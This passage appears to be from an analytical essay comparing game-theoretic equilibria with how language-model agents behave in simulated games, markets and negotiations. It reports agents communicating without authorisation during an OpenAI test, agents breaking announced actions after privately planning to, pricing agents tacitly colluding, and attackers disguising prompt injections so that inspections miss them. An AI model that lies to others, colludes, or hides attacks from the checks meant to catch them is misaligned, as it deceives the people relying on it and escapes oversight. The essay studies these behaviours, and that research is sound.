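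At least some of this was a gamble, although Gans called it a direct sacrifice. In one case that Wijk and colleagues describe, agents ran tests that would have made their own tasks easier if the tests had worked, but would almost certainly have made the agents fail those tasks otherwise. Many of these agents had little to lose. An agent with an impossible task and a π of 0.9 has an expected score of only 0.1. Suppose a test would eliminate that chance but has a 1% probability of producing a method that helps 300 other agents. The expected benefit to them is 0.01 × 300 × 0.9 = 2.7, so the agent would run the test if it gave their gains even 4% of the weight it gave its own.

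This shows how little concern for others would be enough, but doesn't explain where that concern came from. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents worked together on shared tasks, and their willingness to help may have come from the same training. Graber represents this concern with ε but doesn't explain it either, and the version of the model without interaction doesn't need it. That version describes the agents that joined once attacking looked worthwhile, but the agents that puzzled Gans took risks to make it look worthwhile.

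## Equilibrium predictions compared with simulations of language-model agents

Graber had to infer the attackers' payoffs after the event, but an experimenter can set the payoffs in advance, have language models play the game and compare their choices with the equilibrium. The comparison shows more when the experimenter has specified more of the game.

Experiments that use a small game with a known equilibrium can refute the claim that a particular model, under a particular prompt, plays that equilibrium. A match is weaker evidence, because the model may play the equilibrium for reasons unrelated to its payoffs. Role-play experiments state the payoffs but also give each agent a character, and can show which influences its choices more. Simulations of open-ended worlds, like the informal ones described at the start, can show only that a behaviour is possible.

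### Two textbook games in five languages

*Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues, 2025) uses FAIRGAME, a software framework in which language models play games against each other. The games are matching pennies with neutral labels and a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, told as the usual story of two suspects in separate cells. Although the study is about cybersecurity, its prompts mention no network, attacker or defender. The results cover GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers told each agent that it was "cooperative" or "selfish" and ran every set-up ten times in each of five languages.

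In matching pennies, both players should choose at random, which gives each an average payoff of 0. Pairs of cooperative agents instead tended to choose different options, so the player who needed a match usually lost, and the results varied with the language. Chance explains some of this variation. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, one of two random players will average 0.6 or more in about 11% of ten-game sets. But some set-ups gave almost the same result all ten times, which would very rarely happen with random players.

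Average payoffs are a poor test of equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always picks the same option averages 0 against a random opponent, but would lose every game to an opponent who noticed the pattern. Measuring how often the player picks each option would reveal this weakness.

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents mostly defected, and they cooperated more when they didn't know how many rounds there would be. Theory allows for this difference, because players in equilibrium always defect when they know which round is last. When they don't know, the penalties in this game let two players sustain cooperation if each believes there is at least a one-in-three chance of another round. The prompt didn't state that chance, so theory gives no definite prediction for the games of unknown length. The payoffs also can't explain why two cooperative Claude agents had the lowest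 penalties in English and the highest in the other four languages.

### Firms that hold back production

Two studies from 2026 use Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose there are two firms, and each earns its own output times (15 − total output). If one produces y, the other's best response is (15 − y)/2, so at equilibrium each produces 5 and earns 25. If both produced 3.75, each would earn about 28.1, but either could then earn about 31.6 by alone raising its output to 5.625.

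*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) simulated this market with Gemini Pro agents. The agents played the equilibrium when prompted to maximise profit "for THIS round only", and tended to cooperate when their goal covered many rounds. In one run, both agents started with an output of 5. One cut its output to 4 and then to 3.75, the other followed, and by the fifth round both produced 3.75.

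The researchers then forced one firm to raise its output to 5.625. The agent running the other firm raised its own output to 5, then returned to 3.75 after its rival cut production. This response revealed a threat of retaliation that could not be observed while both firms cooperated. Cooperation weakened near the end, with one agent producing 4.5 in the ninth round and output reaching 5.25 in the tenth. Reasoning backward from a known last round predicts an output of 5 from the start, so the agents seem to have reasoned this way only once the end was close.

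Some of the cooperation came from the prompt. In a similar game about sharing network capacity, Yao and colleagues told an agent to establish "a low-bid cooperation state" and to punish a rival that exploited it. When the prompt asked only for the highest total profit, agents changed their actions slowly, and the result depended on where they started.

*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) tested GPT-4 in a market where firms also choose how much to invest in lowering their costs. GPT-4 reached the equilibrium in all three runs against a program that always played it, and in all three against one that played the best response to the previous round. But in nine runs of 300 rounds against another GPT-4 agent, output fell to as little as half the equilibrium level, and average prices were between 10% and more than 80% above the equilibrium price. The two studies agree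 more than their headline findings suggest, since in both a model can find the equilibrium, but two models that face each other for many rounds often produce less than the equilibrium amount.

Deshpande and Jacobson call this tacit collusion. They argue that the agents weren't simply bad at optimising, because they chose nearly the best investment. But the best investment was almost always the maximum allowed, which is easier to find than the best output. They also calculate that firms playing best responses would have returned to equilibrium within about three rounds, but this calculation assumes a different decision rule from the agents'.

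A rule that ignores rivals can produce some of the same results. Suppose a firm in the simpler market changes its output by 0.1 each round, continuing in the same direction while its profit rises and reversing when its profit falls. Against a rival that always produces 5, the firm stays close to 5. If both firms use the rule, their outputs drift from 5 down to about 3.75, because they end up moving together and both earn more profit. But against a rival that best responds to the previous round, the firm's output never settles and moves between roughly 3.7 and 7.5. GPT-4 did settle in that test, so the rule can't explain all of its behaviour. Forcing one firm to raise its output, as Yao and colleagues did, would test for collusion more directly.

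### When a role outweighs the payoffs

In *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026), four agents play an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each makes one choice, such as whether to pollute or produce cleanly. Everyone choosing the green option is an equilibrium in 41 of the 53 scenarios, and nobody choosing it is an equilibrium in the other 12. The researchers varied whether agents received a description of their character's motives and whether they saw the full payoff table, and ran each combination five times with four small open models.

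Agents given character descriptions almost never reached an equilibrium in the 12 polluting scenarios, even when they could see every payoff. Without descriptions and with visible payoffs, Qwen2.5-32B reached an equilibrium in 90% of runs and Qwen2.5-7B in 65%. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B did not reach one under any condition.

The models did much better in the green scenarios, but an agent that ignored its payoffs could do well there too. An agent that always took the green option would reach an equilibrium in all 41 green scenarios and none of the others, for an overall rate of 77%. Qwen2.5-32B, with visible payoffs and no descriptions, responded most to incentives in the polluting scenarios, but its overall rate was only 33% because its rate in the green scenarios fell to 16.6%. The overall rate therefore makes it look far less strategic than an agent that ignores payoffs.

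The agents with descriptions may not have been irrational either. In game theory, a payoff is supposed to include everything a player cares about. If a prompt says that an activist wants to protect the environment but the payoff table rewards the activist for doing nothing, the agent has two conflicting accounts of its goals. In the experiment, the agents usually followed the description. The outcomes were also sensitive to wording, since seven versions of the descriptions produced more than two different outcomes per scenario on average.

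### Broken promises that earn the equilibrium payoff

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then acted, and its action could differ from the one it had announced. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. The study covered 126 combinations of game and group, with 20 trials of each.

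No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude broke none of its announcements in one game and 62% in another, and Llama's rate ranged from 10% to 99%. In the conditions where models broke the most announcements, more than 90% of the breaks were already in the private plan. The planning prompt may have encouraged this by asking for the intended action and the announcement separately.

In the diner's dilemma, one of the games, five people split a restaurant bill equally. Each diner's payoff is 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. Switching to the expensive dish raises a diner's own payoff by 3.8 and lowers each of the others' by 1.2, so in a single round everyone orders it at equilibrium. GPT-5.2 agents announced that they would order the cheap dish, but ordered the expensive one and earned exactly 2. When one Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2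 agents, all five also ordered the expensive dish and earned 2, but by the fourth round they were announcing their orders truthfully. Both results fit the single-round equilibrium, which predicts what the agents order but not what they announce, so the rate of lying can't confirm or refute it.

Llama agents broke 98% of their announcements in the opposite direction, announcing expensive orders but ordering cheaply, and earned 2.99. In a long repeated game, cheap orders can be an equilibrium if the diners retaliate against anyone who switches. But a single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 while the others earned 2.37, a weakness that groups made up only of Llama agents would not have revealed. These payoffs imply that the Llama agent ordered cheaply in about 31% of rounds, losing 3.8 each time, while the others never did. Among four Claude agents, the implied share of rounds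 in which it ordered cheaply was about 52%.

### Varied transcripts with the same ending

Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, distinguishes between using a language model as a solver, which looks for the best move, and as a sampler, which stands in for people and so should hesitate, concede and fail to agree about as often as they do. The solver-sampler mismatch is that making a model a better solver doesn't necessarily make it a better sampler.

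In the experiment, five agents have 15 turns to negotiate a regulation, such as limits on trading by banks or the order of emergency power cuts. On each turn, an agent can support, oppose, concede, make a counterproposal or leave, and it adds a short explanation. An authority decides whatever remains unresolved. The main comparison covers 495 runs with four model families.

Without structured notes, 314 of 315 runs ended with no agreement. With the models' reasoning modes turned on, still none of 135 runs reached agreement, though some of the negotiations looked different. In the electricity scenario, DeepSeek V3.2 agents softened their positions in 14 of 15 runs, and no two runs followed the same sequence of moves, while GPT-5.2 agents made a counterproposal on every turn. A reader would probably find the DeepSeek transcripts much more realistic, but neither model's agents ever reached agreement.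 In the real negotiations over regulations that Andric cites, about a third reach full consensus.

Agreement was possible under these rules. Agents that kept a private notebook with five headings, including concessions and open issues, reached agreement in 141 of 180 runs. Simple scripted negotiators that conceded more as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15. Someone using the simulation to predict whether real parties would settle could therefore conclude that they almost never would or that they usually would, depending on the notebook.

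This doesn't show that the models played badly. They had ranked objectives but no numerical payoffs, so we can't tell whether a compromise was worth more to them than the authority's decision. Refusing to concede may even have been an equilibrium. A run counts as a compromise only if at least two parties keep conceding near the end, so one party can't change the ending by conceding alone. If the parties care only about how the run ends, universal refusal is a Nash equilibrium whatever the payoffs, and mutual concession could be another.

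Missing payoffs cause the same difficulty in open-ended markets with hostile agents, such as Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace. These simulations can measure how often an attack works, but predicting how many sellers would use it also requires the cost of an attack, the penalty for getting caught, the profit from honest selling and the weight sellers give to future sales. Suppose an attack works 30% of the time and a failed one costs the seller 6. The same transcripts would then be consistent with an average loss of 3 per attack if a success earns 4, or an average gain of 7.8 if it earns 40.

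### When reasoning agents should approach equilibrium

The experiments so far don't rule out that agents would reach an equilibrium with enough experience. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that they will under the following conditions:

- The same players meet in an infinitely repeated game and see each other's past actions.
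- Each agent has a finite list of strategies that the others might be using, and the true one is on it.
- Experience eventually rules out any strategy on the list that would call for a different response from the true one.
- Each agent draws a strategy from its list, with probabilities that match its current beliefs, and carries out a best response to it.
- At least one player could announce a single action, let the others respond in their own interest, and still do no worse than the payoff to which a hostile opponent could hold it.

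Play then comes arbitrarily close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. Drawing a strategy at random does little harm once beliefs have settled. If an agent gives 90% probability to one strategy and 10% to another, the loss is at most 18% of the payoff range, and at 99% and 1% it is at most about 2%. Kang also proves a weaker result for agents that only predict the next move and respond to it. These agents reach an equilibrium of the single round, so they can miss cooperation that depends on future rewards.

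The last condition on the list excludes many contests between attackers and defenders. It excludes matching pennies because a player who announces a choice always loses, while one who plays at random breaks even. The choice between guarding against role-play and guarding against translation is excluded for the same reason. The inspection game meets the condition because a defender who announces an inspection gets −1, and no attacker can reduce that payoff. Kang describes the condition as excluding games with no equilibrium in fixed choices, but the inspection game has no such equilibrium and still meets the condition.

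Kang tested the theory with Qwen 3.5-27B in five games, with 20 runs per set-up and at least 200 rounds per run. Kang reports that the results confirm the theory. In the version that met the theory's conditions, the model guessed the opponent's strategy from a supplied list, and the surrounding software simulated possible replies and selected the best.

Deployed agents rarely have this help. A defender's list of possible attackers won't include one who invents a new tactic, and usually won't include one whose provider replaces its model halfway through. Defenders often can't see the attacks that succeeded. The theorem also doesn't limit how long learning takes, and a company may not survive 200 rounds of mistakes while its agent learns. Even when every condition holds, the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach, so two agents in a prisoner's dilemma may settle on permanent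 defection.

### Actions that were never in the model

Agents that write free text and use tools can take actions that no modeller listed, such as building a message board during OpenAI's July 2026 test. Once a simulation has revealed such an action, the modeller can add it to the game with its payoffs and solve again to work out how much it matters. Suppose a simulated attacker in the inspection game finds a way to disguise an injection so that inspections miss it half the time. A disguised attack earns 4 when uninspected and an average of −1 when inspected, so its expected payoff at inspection probability q is 4(1 − q) − q = 4 − 5q. At the old inspection rate of 0.4, that is a profit of 2. The new equilibrium has an inspection rate of 0.8 and an attack rate of 0.2, both double the old ones, and the defender's average loss rises from 1 to 2 per round.

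### A fair test

A single match between a model's behaviour and an equilibrium could be a coincidence. A more demanding test is to change one payoff, hold the others fixed, and check whether behaviour shifts by the amount the equilibrium predicts.

*When Machines Meet Each Other* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates fifty GPT-5 agents that each decide whether to join an activity at price p. An agent that joins receives v + βN − p, where v is its private value, from 0 to 49, N is the number who join, and β measures how much each participant adds for the others. At equilibrium, agents correctly expect the number who join, and that number falls by 10 when the price rises by 7.5 if β is 0.25, or by only 2.5 if β is 0.75.

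The agents correctly expected fewer participants at higher prices but underestimated the effect, expecting too few at low prices and too many at high ones. The table compares their root-mean-square error, in participants, with the errors of two forecasts that need no strategic reasoning, calculated here for the same prices.

| | β = 0.25 | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 agents, no history | 6.7 | 14.0 |
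| GPT-5 agents, rising prices, longest history | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 agents, prices swinging toward the middle, shortest history | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Always predicting 25 participants | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| Counting only agents whose private value exceeds the price | 7.8 | 23.0 |

With no history and a β of 0.25, the agents were barely more accurate than a forecast that ignores other participants. With swinging prices, a short history and a β of 0.75, they did worse than a constant guess. A long history of steadily rising prices brought them much closer to the equilibrium, but they may just have extended the trend.

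For conflicts with adversaries, the inspection game gives sharper predictions. Researchers could match attackers with different defenders each round, so that neither can retaliate later, and show both sides how often others have attacked and inspected. The table gives the attack rate that each of three accounts of the attackers' behavior predicts after a change in payoffs.

| Change | Equilibrium | Attackers ignore payoffs | Attackers respond only to penalties |
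|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty doubled | Stays at 10% | No change | Falls |
| Inspection cost halved | Falls to 5% | No change | No change |

Doubling the penalty doesn't distinguish equilibrium attackers from attackers that ignore their payoffs, because neither would change how often they attack. Halving the cost of inspection does, because only equilibrium attackers would attack less often. The defenders' inspection rate is another check, since it should fall from 40% to 25% when the penalty doubles and stay at 40% when the inspection cost halves.

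Detecting a fall in the attack rate from 10% to 5% with 80% reliability takes about 430 independent rounds in each condition, far more than the ten repetitions in the FAIRGAME study. The rounds should cover several models, languages and descriptions of the task, all with the same payoffs, because repeating one prompt 430 times would show only how a model responds to that prompt. If the attack rate falls when the penalty doubles, under most wordings and after the defenders have had time to adjust, the equilibrium predicts these agents' behavior poorly, even if they attacked exactly 10% of the time before the change.
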